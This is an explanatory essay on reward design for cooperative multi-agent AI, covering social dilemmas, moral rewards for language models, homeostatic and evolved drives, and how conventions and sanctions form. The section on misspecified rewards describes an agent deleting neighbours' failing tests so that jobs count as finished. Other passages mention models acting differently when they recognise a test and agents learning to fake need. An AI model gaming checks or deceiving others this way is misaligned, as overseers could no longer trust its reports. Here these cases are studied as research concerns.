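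It is less clear that the variety itself caused the mixed populations' success in Cleanup. There was no uniform population at 75° to compare them with, so they may have done well because their agents were very generous but mostly not purely altruistic. At an average of 45°, where there were both mixed and uniform populations, the mixed one earned only 6 points in Cleanup.

The angle did affect how individual agents behaved. In the mixed populations that McKee and colleagues examined, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch, kept further away from others while picking, and went to clean the river while apples were still in view. The designers had programmed only the preference, and the agents learned the convention of keeping apart, which protected the patches.

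How much concern agents need for each other also depends on the size of the group. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to be selfish, then gradually increased the share of reward they exchanged. In one game with seven agents, the group earned 295 when each agent valued another's reward at a third of its own and 540 when it valued it at two fifths, with no further gain from sharing more. In their version of Harvest, selfish agents managed the apples well in groups of two to four, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. As with the fish in the lake, the whole group shares the loss from slower regrowth, so a greedy agent's own part of that loss shrinks as the group grows. A reward that works for the four agents on the server may therefore fail when a fifth joins.

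### Programmed opposition and unprogrammed tactics

Designers sometimes want agents to compete. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had teams of one to three agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, at each step, every hider got 1 point if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Teammates therefore had a shared reward that put them in direct competition with the other team.

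The agents received no points for using the objects. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and within another 10 million the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, although Baker and colleagues had expected ramp locking to be the last stage. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built.

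Each new tactic gave the other team a new problem to solve, so the designers didn't have to invent a series of harder tasks. They didn't program cooperation within the teams either. Hiders often fetched separate boxes for a shelter, and teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, while teams of three locked 36% more.

Besides setting the teams against each other, though, the designers provided boxes and ramps, and let each team lock these in place so that the other team couldn't unlock them. When the designers varied the layout less from game to game, fewer of the six stages appeared. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulation let them push themselves along while standing on one. A competitive reward motivates agents to find weaknesses in the environment just as strongly as weaknesses in their opponents' defences.

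### Moral rewards for language models

Language models have already learned a great deal about fairness, but may not act on it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed LLM agents in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and games about contributing to a shared fund, with a moral context that conflicted with their incentives. The agents often failed to behave morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoffs. Designers who want a motive to hold when incentives conflict with it may have to train it into the agents.

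In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) wrote values directly into a reward, rather than using the usual method of having people compare the model's answers. They trained Gemma2-2b, a small language model from Google, by having it play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One reward was utilitarian and equalled the sum of both players' points. The other was deontological, meaning it judged the act itself, and penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

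The model learned to cooperate under these rewards. A model that had first learned to defect for points could also unlearn that selfish strategy when the researchers switched to a moral reward. Some of what the model learned carried over to other simple two-player games, although the utilitarian version tended to cooperate too much.

The formulas help explain that excess. The utilitarian reward is altruism with a *w* of 1, well above the threshold of 2/3. With the payoffs used above, cooperating with a defector gives a combined total of 5 and defecting gives 2, so the reward favours cooperation even with a partner that never returns it. The deontological reward doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't penalise an agent for anything it does to a defector. If a designer added the deontological penalty to the game's own points, it would have to exceed the 2 points an agent gains in one round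 by defecting against a cooperator.

These games differ greatly from a shared server. *MoralReason* (2025) criticised Tennant and colleagues for testing their model only on similar games, and instead trained models to reason through written moral dilemmas. On dilemmas unlike those in training, a model trained in deontological ethics reached an alignment score of 0.657, up by 0.450. Utilitarian training also worked, but training in virtue ethics, which judges character, remained difficult. This is better evidence that a trained value can carry over to new cases, but it covers a model's verdicts on dilemmas in which the model has no rival and no stake in the outcome.

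### Which dispositions are safe

Designers who can train a disposition still have to choose which one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* draws on a 2025 workshop to propose five groups of properties to study: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitments, behaviour towards norms, and strategic skill. The motives include altruism, spite, patience and impartiality between partners. Other properties include keeping commitments even when doing so is disadvantageous, punishing agents that break norms, and being easy to exploit.

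Whether any of these is desirable depends on an agent's other properties and on where it works, so the Foundation does not claim that any of them is. The experiments above support that caution. Willingness to punish preserved the apples in Harvest but did not help in Cleanup. Altruism in an agent that others can easily exploit mostly benefits the exploiters. Dafoe and colleagues add that cooperation takes goodwill and also abilities such as understanding other agents, communicating with them and making credible commitments.

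The Foundation recommends measuring one property at a time across many tasks, and studying separately how each property affects a group. It doubts that more Prisoner's Dilemmas will help, because language models have probably seen the game in training and small changes in wording can alter how they play. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that pursues its goal incompetently can look cooperative by accident, which would give false reassurance about a more capable successor. These doubts also apply to Tennant and colleagues' results, although training on an explicit reward at least shows what caused the change in behaviour.

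### Misspecified rewards

A social preference gives agents new ways to raise their score without doing what the designer intended. On the server, an agent rewarded for its neighbours' finished jobs might delete their failing tests so the jobs count as finished. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues found that a group could score very highly if one of its agents never learned to pick apples, because one fewer agent was taking them. They discarded those runs.

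A preference can also produce unpleasant behavior that its name doesn't suggest. Hughes and colleagues put pairs of agents in separate rooms and gave the one with fewer apples a button that removed the other agent's apples. Agents that disliked being behind pressed it, although they gained no apples. This reduces inequality, as the formula requires. On the server, the same preference could lead an agent to cancel the job of another agent that is ahead.

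Defenders can reply that a flaw in an explicit reward is easier to find and correct than a flaw in a disposition that nobody chose. Measuring more than the total reward helps designers find such flaws. In McKee and colleagues' study, the total didn't show the inequality among altruistic agents, but the median and the equality score did. When Jaques and colleagues multiplied the total by equality, agents with the influence bonus still scored higher than selfish agents. A designer can also combine a social reward with fixed permissions, so that no agent can delete another's tests, however much it would gain.

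These measures don't remove the problem. Someone has to think of measuring equality before a low score can reveal anything. Even Baker and colleagues, who knew their simulation well, did not expect agents to ride on boxes.

### Excessive self-sacrifice

Suppose two companies each run an agent on the server, and each company counts only its own agent's payoff. If both install an altruist with a *w* above 2/3, each gets 3. If one installs an altruist and the other a selfish agent, the first gets 0 and the second gets 5. If both install selfish agents, each gets 1. These are the payoffs of the original Prisoner's Dilemma, so building in altruism has only moved the dilemma from the agents to their owners. A single designer who controls every agent doesn't face this dilemma.

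In a related criticism, Willis and colleagues (2023) argued that built-in social rewards often rely on an innate disposition without explaining where the extra reward comes from, and that self-interested parties may have no reason to adopt them. Linking one agent's drives to another's needs would give its concern for the other a lower-level source, but an owner could still decline to install that link.

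One answer is to make concern for others conditional. Suppose the agents know each other's motives, and a company installs an inequity-averse agent with a β above 0.4. It defects against a selfish agent and gets 1, the same as a selfish agent would get. It can get 3 against another agent like itself, so the company risks nothing by choosing it over a selfish one and may gain 2 points.

Learning agents don't match this calculation perfectly. Hughes and colleagues wrote that their agents that disliked being ahead were quite exploitable, because cooperation required the whole group to have this preference. In a game like Cleanup, an agent may clean the river for a long time before it is clear that nobody else will.

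Willis and colleagues prefer a contract in which each agent commits, before the game starts, to transferring a fixed share of its future reward to the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if both agents give away slightly more than 40%, even a selfish agent does best by cooperating, and each still ends up with 3 points. Neither agent has to be altruistic or trust that the other is. But an agent would be better off if it could take its partner's share and withhold its own, so the contract works only if it is enforced on both sides.

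## The case for starting from primitive drives

A contract for sharing rewards lets agents stay selfish, but someone still has to set the shares and enforce them. Some researchers would rather start from primitive drives and let agents work out such arrangements for themselves. On the shared server, each agent might have only a drive to keep its own backlog short and a memory of how the others have treated it. If someone added a graphics card, the agents would have to find their own way to share it, without a new rule or a change to their rewards.

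### Situations nobody foresaw

The practical argument is that designers can't prepare for everything. In *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development*, Lippi, Mariani and colleagues (2021) accept that designers can build a model of the environment and some plans into a small system that never changes, but argue that a factory's machines can fail in too many ways for anyone to prepare a response to each. They say the factory's system should instead find out for itself whether, for example, it can send material round a broken machine.

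Lippi and colleagues describe how agents could develop this ability. An agent tries out its actions to learn what they do, then uses them to pursue goals. It notices changes it didn't cause, and so learns that others are acting too. The agents then learn to communicate and coordinate, and eventually settle on norms and incentives that let them reach their goals reliably. When conditions change, they repeat the process and can replace norms that no longer work.

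The evidence for starting from primitive drives is still modest. In a two-room smart home, devices experimented with their surroundings and built a model of cause and effect for each room. By merging the two models, they learned to keep the curtain between the rooms closed when one room had to be light and the other dark. Lippi and colleagues acknowledge that a system can't experiment freely in a city where people already live. They suggest training it in a simulator, but then someone has to foresee which situations the simulator should contain.

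This argument is stronger against fixed rules than against social rewards, because agents with social rewards also learn from experience. McKee and colleagues' agents, for example, learned to keep apart while picking apples. To justify starting with simpler drives, defenders need evidence that social order can develop from them.

### Sugarscape

The classic demonstration is Sugarscape, a simulated society that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996. Its agents live on a grid where sugar grows more thickly in some places than in others. Each agent burns a fixed amount of sugar per step and can see a fixed distance. Each step, it moves to the richest free square in view and takes the sugar there, and it dies if its store runs out. Wealth becomes very unequal, with a few agents holding large stores and many holding little, although no rule is about wealth or inequality.

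Epstein and Axtell wanted to explain human societies, not to make agents cooperate. In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), Epstein repeats the motto of this approach: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." To explain a pattern, a modeller must show how it could arise among agents with plausible minds. A model that reproduces inequality is therefore a success, but an engineer might have to redesign server agents that produced the same result.

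Epstein adds two cautions that also matter to engineers. First, growing a pattern doesn't prove that one has found its cause, because different agents may produce the same pattern. Second, every model has to take some things as given. In Sugarscape, for example, the agents trade only after the modellers add a second good and a rule for bargaining over it.

### Reciprocity as a seed

Diau's proposal also aims to explain how social structures arise, but it is meant for simulation with LLM agents. It starts from evidence that exchanges of favours organised human groups long before formal institutions did. In the Kula ring of the Trobriand Islands, people gave prestigious objects to distant partners and expected a return later. The !Kung San of southern Africa shared meat immediately after a hunt and discouraged hoarding. Diau argues that such informal systems become fragile and coercive as groups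 grow, because they depend on people knowing each other. Rules and records then partly replace these systems, and money lets a stranger accept a token of someone else's obligation.

Diau's agents remember past dealings. They also estimate how likely each partner is to return a favour, as *The Cognitive Foundations of Economic Exchange* (2025), a companion paper, explains. If the test-runner on the server lends memory to the compiling agent three times and gets the favour back once, it lowers its estimate and lends less next time. If all four agents behave like this, borrowers that don't repay find it harder to borrow, and repayment may become a norm.

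Diau's account of human reciprocity also includes a felt obligation to return benefits and a satisfaction in helping others. The plan for building agents provides for memory, estimates and adjustment, but leaves out both motives. An agent with these abilities can work out who repays without itself wanting to repay. It may still repay out of self-interest if it expects enough further dealings, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it has no such reason to repay a partner it will never need.

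Researchers also disagree about how simple the human starting point was. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes describes the prevailing theory, that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and proposes an alternative based on cultural evolution. If the prevailing theory is right, human history is a poor precedent for developing norms from general drives, because people started with mechanisms specialised for norms.

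### Reward as relief from a need

Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives primitive drives a mathematical form, which makes it possible to test what grows from them. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature within a survivable range. The agent monitors an internal state, such as its energy, which has a set point. Its drive is a number that grows as the state moves away from the set point, and its reward is the fall in that number:

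reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

The constant β only scales the reward. Suppose the set point is 0, the drive is the square of the distance from it, β is 100 and a meal raises energy by 0.1. For an agent with an energy of −0.5, a meal reduces the drive from 0.25 to 0.16 and earns a reward of 9. At −0.1, the same meal earns only 1. At the set point, the reward is −1 because the meal raises the agent's energy above the set point.

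An apple in Harvest, by contrast, is worth 1 point however many the agent has already picked. A homeostatic agent has a reason to stop when it has enough, which could ease some conflicts over resources. But this doesn't give a full agent any reason to feed a starving one.

### Sharing food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested what would make such agents share. Their first environment imitates an experiment with capuchin monkeys, in which a mesh separates two animals and only one can reach food. One agent, the Possessor, chooses at each step whether to eat or to pass food to the other, the Partner, which can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step unless the agent gets food, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low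 for ten steps in a row.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. They varied whether it could see the Partner's energy and whether the Partner's drive counted towards its own:

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
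| Affective empathy | No | Yes, at half weight | Passed food often, without knowing when the Partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes, at half weight | Passed food selectively, when the Partner needed it |

Both agents survived for long periods only in the affective and full conditions.

The other two environments gave the same result. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to the Partner at the other. Energy fell by 0.003 per step, so a Partner that started at its set point and received nothing would starve after about 333 steps.

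In the other, both agents moved around an open field and could feed themselves or each other. While both were mobile, each had a 1-in-2,000 chance per step of an accident that left it unable to move. It would then die in about 300 steps unless the other agent brought it food. Agents learned to help an immobile partner when their drives were linked, but not when they could only see exactly how hungry the partner was.

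### Working through one step

The first environment is simple enough to show why seeing another agent's hunger didn't help. Yoshida and Man gave high energy a desirability of 0.95 and low energy 0.05, and defined the drive as the negative natural logarithm of desirability. The drive is therefore about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of about 2.94. In the affective and full conditions, the Possessor's total drive is its own drive plus *w* times the Partner's.

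Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If the Possessor eats, its own energy is sure to stay high, but the Partner's stays low. If it passes the food, the Partner's drive falls by 2.94, which lowers the Possessor's total by 2.94*w*. The Possessor also takes a 10% risk that its own drive will rise by 2.94, an expected increase of 0.29. Sharing therefore benefits the Possessor when *w* exceeds 0.1. At the study's value of 0.5, the reduction from sharing is 1.47, compared with the expected increase of 0.29.

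If both are low, eating lowers the Possessor's total drive by 2.94, while passing the food lowers it by 2.94*w*. The Possessor therefore feeds itself first unless *w* exceeds 1. At *w* = 0.5, it eats and can then share at the next step.

This calculation covers only one step. Looking further ahead makes sharing more attractive to a well-fed Possessor, because a fed Partner's energy stays high for ten steps on average, while the Possessor can make up its loss with one meal.

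When *w* is zero, passing food brings the Possessor a risk and no benefit, however clearly it sees the Partner's hunger. Even if the Partner starves and the episode ends, a well-fed Possessor loses no reward, because its drive was already as low as it could go.

The same arithmetic helps explain the generous feeding in the affective condition, where the Possessor could not see the Partner's energy. Over a single step with a *w* of 0.5, a well-fed Possessor does better to pass food whenever the chance that the Partner is low on energy exceeds one in nine.

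### The social term in the seed

In these environments, self-maintenance was not enough to produce sharing, so the seed needed a social term. In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man concluded that the agents seemed to need some motive beyond their own homeostasis. The term they added has the same form as altruism, so they started from primitive drives but ended up writing in a social preference.

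It differs from concern for another agent's points because it depends on need. With the squared drive, a *w* of 0.5 and a Partner whose energy is −0.5, giving the Partner a meal lowers the Possessor's total drive by 0.045, ignoring the time it takes to carry food. Eating the meal lowers it by more than that only if the Possessor's own energy is below −0.275. The Possessor therefore gives up food when slightly hungry but keeps it when hungrier. It also has no reason to feed a Partner that has reached its set point, whereas an altruist that values another agent's points has no such limit.

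However, these experiments are a weak test of Diau's idea. In two of the three environments, the Partner had no way to return a favour. On the open field, it could later rescue the agent that had kept it alive. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the training discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 2,000 steps away counted for practically nothing. The agents therefore had little selfish reason to look after a future rescuer. Agents trained with less discounting that often needed the same partners might learn to help without any link between their drives.

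Linking drives also requires information about the other agent's state. So far the simulation had supplied this directly. In a further experiment, Yoshida and Man gave each agent an outward expression instead, a set of five numbers that a fixed network produced from its internal state. The Possessor learned to read these expressions by practising on its own, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's. The table shows how many steps the pair survived on average in the corridor, with and without this training:

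| Condition | Trained to read expressions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy, using the inferred state | 342 | 295 |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full empathy, using the inferred state | 2,812 | 1,182 |

In the cognitive condition, Partners survived for close to 333 steps, which is how long they would last unfed. Training clearly helped in the full condition, but in the affective condition the results varied too much between runs to tell whether it did. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected untrained Possessors to keep Partners alive for so long, and left the reason for further study.

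The method works because both agents express the same state in the same way. Agents from different companies may not, and an agent whose goal was to get more than its share could learn to appear hungry when it isn't.

### Borrowing drives from people

If the seed needs a social term, designers could copy it from people. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make future AI safe, explores this option in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. Brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical kind of AI that learns and forms motives much as a brain does. Byrnes wants such an AI to have good motives, whether or not it lives among other AIs, while Epstein and Diau try to explain how societies arise.

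Byrnes contrasts two approaches to building AGI. In "controlled AGI", designers choose the AI's goals and build it to pursue them. In "social-instinct AGI", they work out which innate drives lead people to behave kindly and install an edited version of those drives in the AI. The AI's goals then develop from these drives and its experience. Designers would trust it because they understood the process that produced its goals, even if they didn't know exactly what the goals were. Byrnes recommends research on both approaches.

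Human social instincts are a much richer starting point than a drive to maintain energy, but they are still more basic than norms. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) places them in the hypothalamus and brainstem and treats them as the source of compassion, spite, norm-following and the sense of justice. One of the drives Byrnes proposes in *Social drives 2* is Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when their friends and idols react well to them, and bad when they react badly.

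Approval Reward isn't tied to any particular norm. It encourages whatever a group admires, whether that is honesty or baggy jeans. This illustrates the claim that norms can change with circumstances, because a group's norms could shift without anyone editing the drive. But Byrnes also attributes flattery, lying and avoiding blame to it.

A reader of *Social drives 2* questioned how norms get started. Someone who punishes dishonesty can win approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so Approval Reward might sustain a habit of punishing but not start one. Byrnes replied that ordinary conflict could come first. People get angry with those who make their lives worse, and onlookers learn to infer what people value from what makes them angry. Someone can then win approval by getting angry at those who break a norm. The reader found this plausible,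 though Byrnes hadn't worked out every step.

Byrnes argues that experience alone would not give an AI human values. A wolf or chimpanzee raised in a loving human family doesn't develop them, because it lacks the instincts that respond to such an upbringing. Designers would also have more freedom than parents. Byrnes thinks the circuits behind compassion and behind pleasure in others' misfortune are separable, so designers could strengthen one and weaken the other, although this would have side effects.

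Byrnes doesn't claim that the plan will work. An AI with human-like drives would still differ from people in its body, upbringing and perhaps intelligence, so designers couldn't assume that it would behave as people do. They would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine, which doesn't exist yet. According to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the question of what code would produce good social motives is unsolved. In a discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes expressed strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI, but had no proof that it can't. Byrnes also expects competition to favour selfish AIs over generous ones, much as two companies sharing a server might each prefer a selfish agent.

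### Evolving the reward

Designers might avoid writing the social term by hand if an automated search could find it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) provides the theory. The designer chooses a measure of success, called fitness, and a range of environments. The optimal reward function is the one that leads a learning agent to the highest average fitness across those environments, and it needn't resemble the fitness measure.

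Singh and colleagues illustrated this with a single agent in a grid that had food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained fitness only from eating, but couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every function that beat the best reward based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. If avoiding thirst was too rewarding, though, the agent didn't eat often enough.

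The search had in effect produced a thirst drive, although drinking earned no fitness. Concern for other agents might arise in the same way if helping them indirectly raised the helper's own fitness. In a social dilemma, however, helping often benefits everyone except the helper.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, found that this obstacle was real in the games Cleanup and Harvest, played by groups of five agents from a population of 50. Each agent received its own points plus a bonus that a small neural network calculated from every player's recent earnings. The agents learned within each game, while evolution slowly changed the bonus by copying successful networks with small mutations.

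When each agent had its own bonus network and random partners, evolution mostly produced selfish bonuses. In Cleanup, these groups did no better than groups without a bonus, whose total score was about 0. They did only moderately better in Harvest. An agent whose bonus led it to clean the river helped four others outscore it, so its bonus was less likely to spread.

Wang and colleagues found two ways around this. In one, they ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank, so cooperators mostly benefited each other. This worked very well but required an accurate measure of cooperation, such as how long an agent had spent cleaning, which agents can't normally observe.

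In the other, all five players in a game shared one bonus network. Evolution selected the bonus networks by the whole group's score and the networks that chose each agent's actions by individual score. Even with random partners, these groups did as well as agents with the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had written by hand.

The evolved bonuses also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding, while Harvest seemed to require a more complex preference. Evolution has an advantage over a hand-written formula because it could adapt the preference to each game without a designer having to work out the right one.

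But the designers still supplied much of the social concern. The bonus network's only inputs were the players' rewards, given to it without error, and the designers judged it by the group's total. When selection depended on individual scores and partners were random, the agents evolved to be selfish. A company that evolved rewards for its agent on the shared server would also have to choose between selecting for individual and group results. If it counted only its own agent's finished jobs, it might well evolve a selfish agent.

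Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated birth and death instead of ranking agents by a score. Agents that kept up their energy lived longer and had more children, which inherited their reward functions with mutations. Positive rewards for food evolved, but these are very different from concern for others. Wang and colleagues' selfish populations suggest that survival and reproduction alone would not produce such concern. Helping would have to benefit other helpers in particular, as it could if agents lived among their relatives.

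## How conventions and sanctions can form without a designer

Concern for others is hard to evolve, but even selfish agents can follow a convention, such as listing their jobs in queue.txt. They still have to settle on the same file without anyone choosing it for them. If an agent would gain by breaking a norm, the norm also needs sanctions.

### Copying what has worked

Social laws suit designers who know in advance which options the agents will face. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) considered what a designer can do without that knowledge. In their example, robots have worked in a factory for five years when a new kind of part arrives. Either of two attachment devices will do, but if two robots choose different ones, joining their parts requires an expensive conversion. The devices came out three years ago, after the robots were built, so the designer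 couldn't have written a rule that named one of them, but could have written a general rule for choosing between options based on how well each has worked so far.

Shoham and Tennenholtz called their version of this rule highest cumulative reward. An agent adds up its payoffs from each option over some recent period and switches if the other option's total is higher. It doesn't need to know who the other agents are or what the options mean.

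They tested the rule on a game in which two agents meet at random. Each gains 1 point if they have made the same choice and loses 1 if they haven't. On the shared server, the choice could be whether to list jobs in queue.txt or jobs.txt. Suppose agents A and B start with queue.txt, while C and D start with jobs.txt:

| Meeting | Payoff | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both gain 1 | Both keep queue.txt |
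| A and C | Both lose 1 | A's total for queue.txt falls from 1 to 0, which is no worse than its total for jobs.txt, so A stays. C's total for jobs.txt falls to −1, so C switches. |
| B and D | Both lose 1 | B stays and D switches, for the same reasons |

After three meetings, all four agents use queue.txt, and every later meeting adds to its total. If C and D had met first, the same steps could have led everyone to jobs.txt.

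In this game, an agent that copies what has worked is also following the majority of the agents it has met. Each match adds a point to the option that both agents used. Each mismatch takes a point from the agent's own option, which shifts the gap between its two totals by one point toward the other agent's option. The difference between the totals therefore always equals the difference between the number of times the agent has met others using each option.

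Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that agents following this rule will almost certainly reach a convention after enough meetings, and will then never leave it. They also proved that if agents rely only on their own experience, the number of meetings needed grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of agents. This is because some agents wait a long time for their first meeting and have no reason to change until then. Doubling a population from 100 to 200 multiplies this minimum by about 2.3.

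In simulations, the rule came close to that limit when agents forgot old meetings. Shoham and Tennenholtz ran 4,000 trials with 100 agents and 800 meetings, an average of 16 meetings per agent. More than 85% of agents agreed by the end in 3,010 trials when they remembered everything, and in 3,298 when they erased their memories each time they switched choices. Old meetings are misleading because the agents involved may since have changed their choice. But agents with very short memories also did badly, because they had seen too little of the population.

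Having more options slowed agreement only mildly. Shoham and Tennenholtz had to more than quadruple the number of options to halve the number of successful trials.

### Language models that follow the majority

Nobody has to give language models a rule like this. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave groups of LLM agents a choice between two meaningless letters, with half of each group starting on each letter. They repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others and their current letters, and asked which letter it would support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree.

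Most of the models tended to choose the more popular letter. To describe how strongly, De Marzo and colleagues used *m*, the lead of one letter over the other as a share of the group. The chance that an agent chooses the first letter is roughly:

*P* = ½ × [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The number β is the majority force. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

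Suppose 30 of 50 agents support one letter, so *m* is 0.2. With a β of 0, the next agent picks at random. With a β of 1, it joins the majority about 60% of the time, which is the majority's existing share, so the majority doesn't tend to grow. With a β of 3, it joins 77% of the time and the majority grows. The group therefore needs a β above 1 to move towards agreement.

Complete agreement requires a higher β, because even in a unanimous group an agent occasionally picks the other letter. When β is 2, this happens about 1.8% of the time, which on average produces less than one dissenter in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues put the threshold for full agreement at about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

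Groups of 50 agents reached agreement in all 20 simulations when they ran on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, and in none when they ran on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo. For most models the majority force weakened as the group grew, which limited how large a group could be and still agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. The evidence is thinnest for the largest groups, because the researchers timed how long 1,000 agents took to agree in only one run, with GPT-4 Turbo. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the limits are weak evidence about current models.

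The cause of the limits is also unclear. De Marzo and colleagues link them to the social side of the task, because the models did about as well on simple counting tests with longer lists. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the models have trouble detecting a slim majority in a long list. If that is right, a designer could help a large group agree by showing each agent a count.

This works well only when the choice is meaningless. When the options were "Yes" and "No", the models strongly preferred "Yes". *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that De Marzo said the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

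### When training picks the convention

In another experiment, described in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026), Ashery and colleagues (2025) gave LLM agents both a memory and a reason to agree. They repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24, and each agent chose one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but didn't know that it belonged to a larger group. The groups reliably settled on one name. That name differed between runs, but groups settled on some names much more often than individual agents' preferences would suggest.

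In a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), Flint and colleagues found that this kind of bias grows with the population. When agents chose between two competing words, interaction could amplify an individual preference, reverse it or create one where single agents had none. Above a certain population size, every group that agreed chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. To study the largest groups, the researchers replaced the language models with simple agents that chose words with the same probabilities.

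Anagnou and Salge propose counting a shared behaviour as a norm only if similar groups can end up with different behaviours. Below Flint and colleagues' threshold, the agents' history determines which word they use, as with queue.txt and jobs.txt. Above it, the models' training in effect determines the word, even though no designer specified it. A team that runs its agents only once can't tell whether history or training produced the shared word.

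### Why a social dilemma needs more than copying

A determined minority can overturn a convention, but an agent that abandons it alone only harms itself. This differs from a social dilemma, where an agent gains by defecting alone.

Agents that follow the highest cumulative reward rule, choosing the action with the higher total reward, can end up cooperating even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's version, two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors lose 2 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner loses 3. When defectors keep meeting one another, their totals for defecting fall below their totals for cooperating, so they switch. If everyone eventually cooperates, each meeting adds another point to their totals for cooperating, so no agent defects again.

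Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this eventually happens, but in their simulations it took so long that they considered the rule useless for most practical purposes. The result also depends on agents looking only at their own past payoffs. An LLM agent that can read the rules of the game may notice at once that defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff of 3. Imitating the highest scorer would be even worse, because when a cooperator meets a defector, the defector scores higher.

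Such agents will keep cooperating only if something makes defection less rewarding. Group members can do this themselves by punishing defectors, but then each member needs a reason to punish.

### The norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt his simulations in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005) and describe the rules in detail. In the norms game, 20 agents take turns getting a chance to defect. Each time, the simulation draws a number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given other agent will see a defection.

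Each agent has two traits. It defects if its boldness is greater than *S*. If it sees another agent defect, its vengefulness, *V*, is the chance that it will punish the defector. An agent on the server with a boldness of 0.3, for example, would start a long job at noon if each of the others had less than a 30% chance of noticing. The payoffs are:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| An agent defects | 3 to the defector, −1 to each of the others |
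| An agent punishes a defector | −9 to the defector, −2 to the punisher |

Suppose the 19 other agents all have the same vengefulness, *V*. A defector gains 3 points, but each of the others has a probability *S* of seeing the defection and a probability *V* of then punishing it, which takes away 9 points. The expected penalty is 19 × 9 × *SV*, or 171*SV*, so defecting loses points on average when *SV* exceeds 3/171, or about 0.018. If everyone always punishes the defections they see, a 2% chance of detection by each agent is enough to deter a defector. If they punish only a tenth of the time, the chance has to be about 18%.

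Defection is also harder to deter when there are fewer potential punishers. Only three others can punish an agent on the four-agent server, so with the same payoffs, the agent would gain from defecting until *SV* reached 1/9. Even if all three punished every defection they noticed, each would have to notice more than 11% of defections to deter the agent.

Axelrod let the traits evolve. After four rounds, agents that scored well above average left two copies of themselves, those well below average left none and the rest left one, with occasional random changes. An agent's success therefore depended on its score relative to the others. Defecting also lowered the others' scores, so the point at which it stopped being advantageous moved to 4/169, or about 0.024.

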